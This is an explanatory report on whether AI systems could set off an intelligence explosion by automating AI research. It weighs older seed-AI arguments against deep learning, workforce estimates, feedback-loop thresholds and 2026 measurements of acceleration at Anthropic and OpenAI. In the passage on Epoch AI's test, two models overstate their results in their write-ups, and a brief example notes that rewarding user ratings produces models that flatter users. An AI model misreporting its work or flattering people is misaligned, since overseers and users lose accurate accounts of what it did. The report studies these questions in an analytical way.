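In the older picture, which the forum page *Seed AI* describes and Chollet attacked in 2017, a general AI improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help. In an essay that Gizmodo quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that such an AI could "rewrite its code from scratch". His 2008 post *What I think if not why* predicted that cascades of improvement would then carry the AI close to the limits of the hardware it already had. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Hanson and Yudkowsky argued, wrote with some irony that the idea was attractive because an AI that understood every line of its own code would not need trial and error.

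A present language model is in a much worse position because its abilities lie in billions of numbers that training has adjusted, and nobody, including the model, can read them like a program. The code that runs the training is readable, and AI systems do improve it, but they usually have to train a model with a change to find out whether it helps. Today a company's whole research process improves itself, including its staff, AI systems, data and chips, rather than a model alone. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reasonably asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to.

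In the 1960s, Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, which would learn from positive and negative reinforcement much as a child does. He also expected it to be expensive. Simulating all the neurons of a brain at ten dollars each would cost about a hundred billion dollars, and he doubted that anyone would provide more than about £100 million. In these respects his picture is closer to present AI than the seed AI of forty years later, a program that would edit itself. The forum post *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* accepts that a seed AI was Yudkowsky's leading guess before deep learning succeeded, but doubts that this was why he and his colleagues wrote so much about self-improvement.

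The shift to deep learning helps the sceptic because a company needs chips, money and often several months to train each new model, while a program that edited itself might restart within seconds. Anthropic expects that even if AI systems built their successors with little human involvement, the supply of computing power would largely set the pace. Better software can be used almost at once, as Chan and colleagues point out, whereas better hardware usually has to wait years for factories and construction. A software-driven explosion is in this sense a later version of Yudkowsky's cascade, since both would have to rely on existing chips.

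Yudkowsky's prediction about the pace of self-improvement has also become less convincing. According to the forum summary *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, he argued that a process capable of improving other processes, once turned on itself, should either stall or "FOOM", and that progress at anything like a human pace was extremely unlikely. AI companies have so far seen a moderate speed-up, which falls between the two. This doesn't fairly test his prediction, because people still do part of the research. But an intermediate outcome is much easier to imagine when every round of improvement includes a training run.

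### Twenty million researchers

Deep learning helps the case for an explosion because a company pays to train a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. In 1962 the British scientist B. V. Bowden said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. I. J. Good replied that such a machine could probably be made ultraintelligent for double the cost. Another answer is that the usual method takes more than twenty years to produce each researcher, while a trained model can be copied almost immediately.

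Chan and colleagues estimate how many automated researchers one developer could run by dividing the text it can generate in a day by the text that corresponds to one researcher's working day. They count text in tokens, which are pieces of words or short words. OpenAI alone has enough computing power for running models to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly the length of four novels. The result is:

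10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

That is 20 million researchers. The number of tokens per researcher-day could easily be wrong by a factor of ten either way, so Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million researchers.

The calculation assumes that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's systems. This could be wrong, since developers often improve a model's answers by letting it write much more first. The calculation also assumes that the company would devote all of its capacity for running models to this work, leaving none for paying customers. The least secure assumption is that future systems will need no more than half a million tokens to do a day's work at the standard of a top researcher. That figure is how much the models wrote during the test, whether or not they did as well as a person would have done in a day.

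The workforce would still be large even if the estimate were far too high. If an expert-level system cost ten times as much per token, needed ten times as many tokens and got only a tenth of the computing power, the company could still run 20,000 automated researchers. Leading developers now employ thousands of people. The estimate is therefore good evidence that a developer could run a very large number of automated researchers, but much weaker evidence about what they would achieve, because copies may repeat one another's work and would need chips for experiments.

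The number of automated researchers could then grow without any new chips. The price of running a language model at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. If the cost of running an automated researcher fell as fast, the workforce would grow a hundredfold in about 25 months at the slower rate and about 8 months at the faster one. The number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much. Some of the fall in price came from cheaper hardware, so growth from better software alone would take longer.

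### Feedback that starts below human level

In the usual account, human-level AI arrives first and then begins to improve itself. Chalmers allowed that the process could start well below human level, but he wrote that a human being was still the clearest example of something that could amplify intelligence, and that less intelligent systems might not be able to. The only artificial example he mentioned was the Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a self-improving program that nobody had built.

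Trained networks have much more uneven abilities than people, so a machine that is weak overall could still excel at AI research. His caution would be hard to answer if intelligence were a single quantity, because a machine duller than people in every way would hardly be better at designing machines.

Chalmers's suggestion of replacing intelligence with a specific capacity allows for this. In his fuller version, G is a capacity that amplifies itself and H is some other capacity that people care about. If people can build systems with more G than they have themselves, and if a large enough gain in G always brings some gain in H, then both G and H will explode. The same machine need not be good at both, as long as a machine with more G is better at creating other machines that have H.

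Patel's argument has this form, with skill at AI research as G and general ability as H. An automated researcher does not need to be able to edit videos if it can help build a system that can. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project call the first system a "superhuman AI researcher", which could take over AI research and perhaps little else, and the second a "top-expert-dominating AI", which could do all white-collar work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects the first to lead quickly to the second.

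Chan and colleagues think AI research may be the first work to be automated, because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. Automating it would also give a company a large advantage over its competitors, and AI companies have better data on their own work than on anyone else's.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, writes that earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he changed his mind because of how quickly AI systems began to solve open problems in mathematics. He grants that these systems have not yet shown that they can ask profound new questions, which is a serious limitation in mathematics, where the aim is to understand. But AI companies mostly want to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, and they can use it without a theory of why it works. Testing thousands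 of minor changes could be very valuable in AI research, even though settling thousands of minor conjectures would add little to mathematics.

Patel's example is the transformer, which researchers introduced in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks somebody could have invented it two years earlier, and several of its ideas were already known. Machines that tirelessly connect ideas from neighbouring fields might have found it sooner. But the example benefits from hindsight, because researchers in 2015 could have combined many other ideas, and nothing showed which combination would matter most.

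In his later replies to critics, Patel predicts that automated research will produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. He expects general ability to follow because GPT-6 does basically everything better than GPT-3. But he also calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that could not do his video editor's job. If the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 did not produce a machine that can learn an ordinary job, it is not obvious that the same amount of progress again would. Such a year would still be an intelligence explosion in this report's sense, even if the resulting AI could not do the editor's job.

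### Cindy Wu's objection

Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objected on the social network X that a machine can improve its score on a measure only after someone has defined the measure. The definition also has to hold up when the machine is trained to score well on it. For example, a company that wants helpful answers might reward those that users rate highly, and end up with a model that flatters its users. Avoiding this takes carefully made data and practice tasks. Wu thinks that turning vague ideas into such measures is most of the work of making general AI, and that Patel skips it by assuming that AI will automate the data.

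Patel first answers that measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and how quickly a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that methods invented for one purpose tend to be useful for others. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also proved good at predicting text and generating images. Developers first tested reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and now use them in many fields.

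These measures are precise, but they may not capture general ability. In Interconnects, Lambert says nobody knows whether better prediction will be economically valuable. Erdil similarly seems to doubt that a machine that can beat every game will soon be able to do every job. In Patel's account of Erdil's discussion with Kokotajlo, Erdil expects AI systems in 2027 that can beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, but he expects full automation to take over a decade longer. Patel's own measure is stricter because it concerns how quickly the machine learns.

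On data, Patel relies on an experiment that he and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, ran with perhaps $100,000 of computing. They compared public datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data had done more than better designs to improve pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The data improved mainly through better filtering and better methods of generating artificial text, which AI researchers can develop without being experts in any other field. Patel concludes that machines able to do AI research could do this work too.

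That is a good answer for pre-training, but Wu's objection is stronger for later stages. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a $10 billion industry that makes practice tasks for AI companies. To teach a model to handle a cross-border company takeover, for example, a supplier hires a specialist to design the documents and spreadsheets and decide what counts as success. AI agents increasingly help with this work, but they still depend on the specialist to know what a good result looks like. If every field needs its own specialists, general ability will arrive one field at a time, and automating AI research will speed this up less than Patel expects.

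AI agents might also lack the judgment that AI research requires. Salvaggio cites a study in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers and the original researchers graded the results. The agents did the engineering well but failed at the rest, because they did not learn from feedback or abandon approaches that were clearly failing. This damages Patel's case more than a machine's inability to edit videos does, since research needs these skills. However, the study tested the agents of mid-2026, so it cannot show how long the weakness will last.

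Anthropic argues that progress in AI depends less on such judgment than people think. Ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and between them researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. People could keep choosing research directions while machines did everything else. The company admits that people would then become the bottleneck, and it has already found that its staff's reviews of new code delay work that AI systems have finished. This arrangement might speed up research a good deal, but it could become an explosion only if people's share of the work kept shrinking.

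### When a surviving objection no longer protects against an explosion

If AI research can be automated first, an objection to human-level AI may be correct without ruling out an explosion. Suppose that machines never learn to do jobs in which feedback is rare and ambiguous. They would then fall short of the whole range of human work. That is a sufficient reason to dismiss an explosion only if AI research is one of those jobs, although it used to seem sufficient by itself. The earlier probability example added only a small term for the chance of an explosion without human-level AI. Someone who accepts Patel's argument has to make that term much larger.

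A surviving objection therefore counts against an explosion only if improving AI depends on the missing ability. AI research clearly depends on telling promising directions from hopeless ones, so the objection that machines cannot do this still applies. An inability to learn a particular employer's tastes matters less, although researchers also learn a good deal from their colleagues that nobody writes down. Machines that could not manage a restaurant or comfort a patient might still be able to train better models.

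Sceptics can also accept the first half of Patel's argument and reject the second. Machines might become extremely good at making training more efficient without improving much at anything else, in which case G would explode but H would not. This is a correlation obstacle in Chalmers's sense, and Wu's objection is best understood as a reason to expect one. Lambert gives another in Interconnects, where he calls it a big leap from models getting better at some things to models getting better at building themselves, though his version would keep G from exploding as well.

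### What happened to each objection

Deep learning weakened several objections to an intelligence explosion and strengthened several others, compared with the older picture of a machine that rewrites its own program.

| Objection to an explosion | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a better mind requires a full understanding of minds | Weakened | Training improves a network without anyone understanding how it works |
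| It takes a civilisation to design AI, not a single mind | Weakened | A developer can run millions of copies, which can share their results |
| People are already near the upper limit of intelligence | Weakened | Trained systems far surpass the best people at Go and solve problems that defeated the best mathematicians |
| Systems that learn from people stall at human level | Weakened | Practice on problems with checkable answers takes them beyond their human examples |
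| Research needs more computing power than is available | Strengthened | Training a new model and testing most new ideas both use chips |
| Each generation takes too long | Strengthened | A large training run can last months |
| Good training data will run short | Strengthened | Networks learn from enormous numbers of examples, which a program that understood its own code might not need |
| A few tasks will resist automation | Strengthened | The abilities of trained systems are uneven, so they may excel at most of a job and fail at the rest |
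| Automated researchers will duplicate one another's work | Strengthened | Copies of one model have the same training and the same blind spots |
| Each improvement is harder to find than the last | Left alone | There are more data, but estimates of the returns to research effort still fall on both sides of 1 |
| Physics limits what any machine can do | Left alone | The limits are the same for every kind of program |

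Most of the objections that deep learning weakened deny that machines could get far beyond people, while most of those it strengthened concern how fast machines could do so. An explosion is fast by definition, so a sceptic who can no longer rely on the first group can still have a good case against one. The separate claim that progress will stop near the human level has become harder to defend.

Hanson's argument about small insights doesn't fit into either group. Most advances in deep learning have been incremental, which supports his account of how AI improves. This is evidence against the lone machine that Yudkowsky described in 2008, but much weaker evidence against an explosion driven by millions of automated researchers. The argument is therefore a weaker reason to doubt an explosion now than it was when Hanson made it.

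Diminishing returns are the most important objection that deep learning left unsettled. In 2013, Yudkowsky treated an explosion as a question about the returns a mind gets from using its abilities to improve itself, and called it an open problem. Researchers now have more than a decade of rapid progress to study, but they disagree about what it implies. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) calculates that the feedback from self-improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, even with full automation. By contrast, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates were all high enough for progress to accelerate.

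Computing power has grown alongside research staff, which is consistent with both conclusions. Naam emphasises that maintaining the pace of progress has taken exponentially more resources, so he expects progress to slow if those resources stop growing. He accepts that he may be wrong and asks for better data. Chan and colleagues specify that the data should show how companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Most of those figures are available only to the companies.

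## What has been measured of AI speeding up AI research

AI companies publish few figures about their own research, but outsiders got to see some in the autumn of 2026. Discussion of the results often conflates three findings: that AI helps researchers, that AI progress has become faster, and that the acceleration causes further acceleration. AI tools could double a company's pace of progress this year without the resulting better models raising it further. In that case, AI has helped and progress is faster, but the acceleration has stopped. The pace could also double because the company bought more chips, with no help from AI.

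### How much AI helps researchers

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2024. Anthropic attributes the increase to its model Claude starting to run code in 2025, instead of only suggesting it, and starting to work alone for longer periods in 2026. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

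Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, examined what eight times as much code implies for research as a whole. If each line is as good as before, coding agents more than double a researcher's output in every standard economic model he considered. In a simple model of this kind, output depends equally on code and on everything else a researcher does, so eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If only half the code were useful, output would double. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and his conclusion.

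OpenAI measures effort instead of code, and its research organisation now logs 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In June 2026 the agents' effort was still below the human total. Researchers at the 90th percentile use more than $7,000 worth of AI output a day at customer prices. These figures measure inputs to research, so they include any time agents spend on useless work.

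METR's pilot experiment *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured results more directly. It randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave each participant eight hours of active work to speed up the same model fine-tuning program. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study measures how much a better model adds, which is the quantity a theory of feedback depends on, but only for a task with a clear score. It does not measure AI's total contribution, because nobody worked without AI.

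AI systems do much worse when they also have to come up with the idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye 2026, for Epoch AI) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The AI agents spent thousands of dollars' worth of chip time on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at best 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. The test used only one method, so a lucky guess could have changed the scores a great deal, but neither model came close to matching the human method. In the study of unpublished papers that Salvaggio cites, the original researchers rejected both projects that agents had carried out.

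AI with these failures can still make researchers much more productive. A person who knows which experiment to run can save days by handing over the coding, even if the assistant would never have thought of the experiment. The failures matter more for later progress, because people will slow the research if they have to supply every important idea.

### Whether progress at Anthropic has become faster

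The most detailed study of a company's research so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

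METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before.

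The result depends on which models the analysis includes and what shape of trend it allows. With public models alone, one can argue that the only change of pace was a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that this is hard to maintain given the unreleased models in METR's data. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) replotted the data and found that a jump followed by a moderately steeper trend also fits well.

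| Way of estimating the trend | New pace compared with the old |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, including all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| An earlier Anthropic estimate, before the newest internal models | about 1.7 times |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 times, plus the jump |

All of these figures are above 1, which is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's progress on benchmarks has sped up. The figure across all developers is lower, which METR says may be because the earlier scores for Anthropic's models are too low or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Anthropic's models also get close to full marks on more and more of its benchmarks, which leaves less room to measure further improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in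 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure in public models too.

AI's share of the acceleration is much less certain. METR guesses that AI caused most of it, perhaps 80%. By that estimate, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, it would have risen only to about 1.2 without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thinks that other factors unrelated to AI probably played a part in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers reported "signs of life".

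Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and according to METR it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. The omissions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which economists need to judge whether the acceleration could continue. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and improving its models.

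Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in pace in late 2025, but the cause may have been reasoning training rather than AI assistance. In a recent entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the forum writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress sped up by about the same factor in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which train heavily on problems with checkable answers. Nobody credited coding agents for that speedup, because they were not yet good enough. If AI assistance had since doubled the pace again, one might expect the leading models to be improving at four times the original rate, but each company seems to have doubled its pace only once.

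Epoch AI's figures support the first half of this account. Since September 2024, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. But the account does not rule out a contribution from AI at Anthropic, and METR saw evidence about causes that nostalgebraist had not. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that progress accelerated with reasoning models on three of four measures of capability. The fourth measure used a test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Progress may therefore have sped up mainly on the kinds of task that companies train for.

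Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In a public document in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has plausibly doubled the pace of research. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

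### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by more than that. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the private version.

Cotra reasons that AI improves through both better software and more computing power. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing power still contributes one unit, software must contribute three to double the total from two to four, so software progress must triple. If software already contributed two-thirds of the total, a 2.5-fold increase would be enough. Because the speed-up is uncertain, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

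Researchers also need chips for their experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing power matter equally, so labour must increase by the square of the increase in software progress, or four to nine times. She raises this estimate to perhaps ten because faster research uses up easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about twelve times in their own work.

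The assumption of equal weights makes a large difference. A 2.5-fold increase in software progress requires about 6 times as much labour if the weights are equal, but 3.7 times if labour has a weight of 0.7, and 21 times if it has a weight of 0.3. Cotra also infers the tenfold gain in labour from the doubling of progress and AI's responsibility for it, so the gain is not separate evidence for either.

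Even so, her calculation is evidence about the computing bottleneck. Under the earlier formula with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, no amount of extra labour could make research more than twice as fast. If AI assistance has made software progress 2.5 times as fast, the bottleneck is less severe than the formula implies. A sceptic can answer that if researchers have become ten times as productive and progress has only doubled, something is holding back most of the benefit.

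### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published a different measure, log-perplexity, for 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5, tested on code from its own software. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. It is lower when the model gives a higher probability to what comes next.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls more in nine months than it did in the previous three years.

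The ratio is so high partly because the earlier rate was so low. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. The company made most of its progress during those years in the later stages of training, which the loss does not measure. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

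In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) therefore proposes an explanation that doesn't depend on help from AI. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem by March 2026, and could then apply two years of ordinary human research and a large stock of unused computing power all at once. On the two fitted lines, the loss fell by about 0.19 over four years, an average of just under 0.05 a year, so a delay followed by catching up could account for much of the sevenfold difference. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas it could keep falling at the same rate or faster if AI is doing more and more of the research.

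Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely, but mentions that the models divide text into tokens differently, which may affect the comparison between older and newer ones. OpenAI acknowledges that the test used only a small amount of text.

Broader measures of capability do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. If so, a model could become much better at prediction without improving as suddenly on benchmarks.

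Anthropic responded in December by publishing its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool because it can help forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The loss data are therefore good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining has improved much faster in 2026, but weaker evidence about AI progress as a whole. They also do not show how much of the improvement came from AI.

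### What a self-sustaining acceleration requires

Cunningham and colleagues derive the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, one that needs no growth in staff or chips, from two feedback effects. Better algorithms can make the next improvement easier or harder to find, whoever is looking for it. They also make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find improvements faster. Progress accelerates by itself if:

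a + (b × c) > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%:

- *a* is the direct effect of better algorithms on the rate at which researchers add further improvements.
- *b* is the effect of better algorithms on AI capabilities.
- *c* is the effect of AI capabilities on the rate at which researchers add improvements.

The threshold is 1 because growth is measured as a percentage. If algorithms become 10% better, researchers have to add improvements more than 10% faster for the percentage growth rate to rise. The effects *b* and *c* multiply because one follows from the other, so if either is zero, the loop through AI capabilities has no effect.

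In an invented example, *a* is −0.2, because ideas get harder to find, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 2. The total, *a* + *bc*, is 0.8, so progress slows down. If *c* rises to 3, the total becomes 1.3 and progress speeds up, even though ideas are no easier to find. In the simplest case of full automation, the condition for progress to speed up is the same as *r* being greater than 1.

Of the three, *c* is the least certain. A shortage of human judgment, chips for experiments, or chips to run AI researchers could reduce it, and it can change quickly as AI learns to do more of the work. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to report the share of technical advances their models produce, which would measure AI's contribution more directly than counts of code.

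They also roughly estimate, from reports of how much AI helps engineers, that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has made AI research about 9% more productive since coding agents appeared. For acceleration to sustain itself, the gain has to be at least 15% a point. At 14 points a year, a 9% gain per point multiplies productivity by about 3.3 in a year, and a 15% gain multiplies it by about 7. The estimated gain is below the threshold, but they think it has been growing and may reach 15% soon.

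The tenfold gain that Cotra estimated two months later would not necessarily meet the threshold of 15% a point. According to dprkay, Anthropic's index rises by about 29 points a year in METR's chart. If its scale is similar to Epoch AI's, and the whole tenfold gain came within that year, each point raised productivity by only about 8%. A 15% return would have required a 58-fold gain. But if researchers were already three times as productive when the last eight points began, and ten times as productive when they ended, the recent return would be about 16% a point, just over the threshold. Whether the threshold is met depends on how much the latest improvements in AI have added, which cannot be determined from the total gain alone.

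None of the measurements comes from a period when both staff and chips stayed constant. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the acceleration at Anthropic, but the computation was still growing. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind this conclusion. The conclusion also covers only the near future, while the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration has to hold for as long as the acceleration lasts.

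Cunningham and colleagues also allow that progress may accelerate only in the abilities that help to improve algorithms, which Chalmers called a correlation obstacle. METR's conclusion doesn't rule this out, because it concerns well-specified tasks.

### Naam's argument that the feedback is too weak

Naam uses the same model as Cunningham and colleagues but is much more pessimistic. They estimate that the gain from each point has to rise by about two-thirds, from 9% to 15%, whereas he thinks the loop has to become five to ten times as strong. The disagreement comes mainly from the different inputs to the model.

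Naam thinks the feedback loop is weak, and he cites benchmark scores, METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete, and OpenAI's data. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks and that gains in progress are much smaller than the impressive figures for AI use. He adds that better AI may be needed just to maintain the present pace. If he is right, a company could get a lot of help from AI without speeding up, because the help would only offset the growing difficulty of research.

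There are two objections to his evidence. First, a benchmark index has no natural unit, so a steady rise of 14 points a year does not show that the feedback is constant. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that a point gained at a high level adds more to research than one gained at a low level. Second, his observation that there was no sign of runaway acceleration dates from September, when public models still gave little evidence of more than a single jump. METR published the trend for Anthropic's unreleased models six weeks later.

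OpenAI's loss data, which appeared later still, make it harder to maintain that nothing is accelerating. But they do not refute the estimate of five to ten times, because that estimate depends on how much AI contributes to the next improvement. The loop could be as weak as Naam believes if OpenAI was catching up on two years of neglected pretraining, but he has probably underestimated its strength if AI systems found most of the improvements themselves. We can't tell which is the case unless OpenAI publishes where the improvements came from.

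The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has argued that new data may not settle the dispute, because each side interprets them through its own assumptions. For example, if a tenfold gain for researchers only doubles progress, someone who expects an explosion will notice how much of the work AI has taken over, while a sceptic will notice how little of the gain reaches the final result.

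Some people have changed their minds in response to data, though, when they had committed to a number beforehand. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, who adds that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Many readers of the assessment now expect powerful AI sooner. Similar forecasts about the loss curve, or about progress at a company whose supply of chips stopped growing, would test the feedback better than another attempt to explain past trends.
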